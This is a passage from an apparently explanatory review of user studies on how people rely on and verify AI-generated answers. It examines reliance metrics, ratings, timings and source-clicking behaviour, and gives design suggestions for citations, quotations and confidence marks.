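The measure also counts all words equally, however important they are. If somebody corrects "48" to "52" in a draft with 200 counted words, reliance is still 0.995. Rewriting half of the sentences for style would lower it much more, even if it corrected nothing. Participants could therefore have made better edits with PaperTrail without making more of them. The study can't rule this out because the researchers didn't assess the quality of the edited texts.

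A study of 26 people is also too small to rule out a moderate change in the amount of editing. The scores varied so much that, by a rough calculation, the true difference could be about 0.1 in either direction. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, for reasons that included rushing through without using the tools and giving up on the tools because of delays. This makes the test of the features fairer, but people like those excluded may be the ones who rely on the text most in everyday work.

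A longer study could settle some of this. Researchers could put known errors into drafts from the participants' own fields, give participants a few days to revise the drafts, and count how many errors each person corrected and how many correct statements each person made wrong.

### What ratings, timings and behaviour can show

Ratings are a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised participants' average confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although most of those answers were wrong. High ratings, such as those for FootprintRAG, therefore don't show that people produced better summaries. Ratings are still useful because they are the only direct way to learn how people feel about an answer, and people stop using tools they dislike.

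The time readers spend checking an answer is hard to interpret on its own. Readers may be quick because they found the evidence easily or skipped it, and slow because they were careful or lost. HANSEL's users checked answers faster, with no clear change in accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources increased the average time spent on wrong answers that came without explanations from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes, and accuracy also rose.

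Records of behaviour show what people do rather than what they say they do, but the setting still affects that behaviour. Participants whom Kim and colleagues watched in person opened sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. In Pew Research Center's study of people's normal searches, they clicked a link inside the AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with one. The tasks differ too much to attribute all of these differences to observation. But people seem to check more when checking is part of an assigned task, so laboratory studies probably overestimate how much sources help at home.

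Agreement with the AI is informative only if the researchers know which answers are right. If a new display reduces agreement from 80% to 70%, users may have caught more errors or rejected more correct answers. Researchers need to include both correct and incorrect answers in the study to tell which happened.

### What designers can take from the experiments

The results support putting a short quotation from the source next to the statement, so that readers can check it without leaving the page. Warren and colleagues' participants read far more evidence than people usually do when given links. However, none of these studies randomly assigned people to see the same evidence either as a link or on the page, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

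The quotation should come with the publisher's name and the date. Participants looked for this information when it was missing, and the date of the newspaper article is one of the few warning signs in the museum example.

Longer explanations need more caution because they increased agreement with wrong answers in one experiment and reduced how much participants read the evidence in the other. Kim and colleagues suggest placing the sources above the explanation, which would be easy to test.

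Citations can raise trust even when nobody opens them, so a service should check that a page supports a statement before displaying the link. Adding more links is no substitute for this check, since participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment trusted answers with five links no more than answers with one.

Confidence marks need similar checks. Martin-Boyle and colleagues summarise laboratory studies in which highlighting uncertain words helped people catch errors or rely less on wrong answers. But such marks often slowed people down and didn't reliably help them accept right answers while rejecting wrong ones. A service that shows confidence as a percentage should first test whether answers marked 90% are right about 90% of the time.

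Warnings probably work best when they are few and appear in the text the person is about to use. For the museum question, the answer could be "48 euros according to a newspaper, but a museum notice gives 52 euros from 1 November". The visitor would see the conflict without opening a link, if the search had passed the notice to the model.
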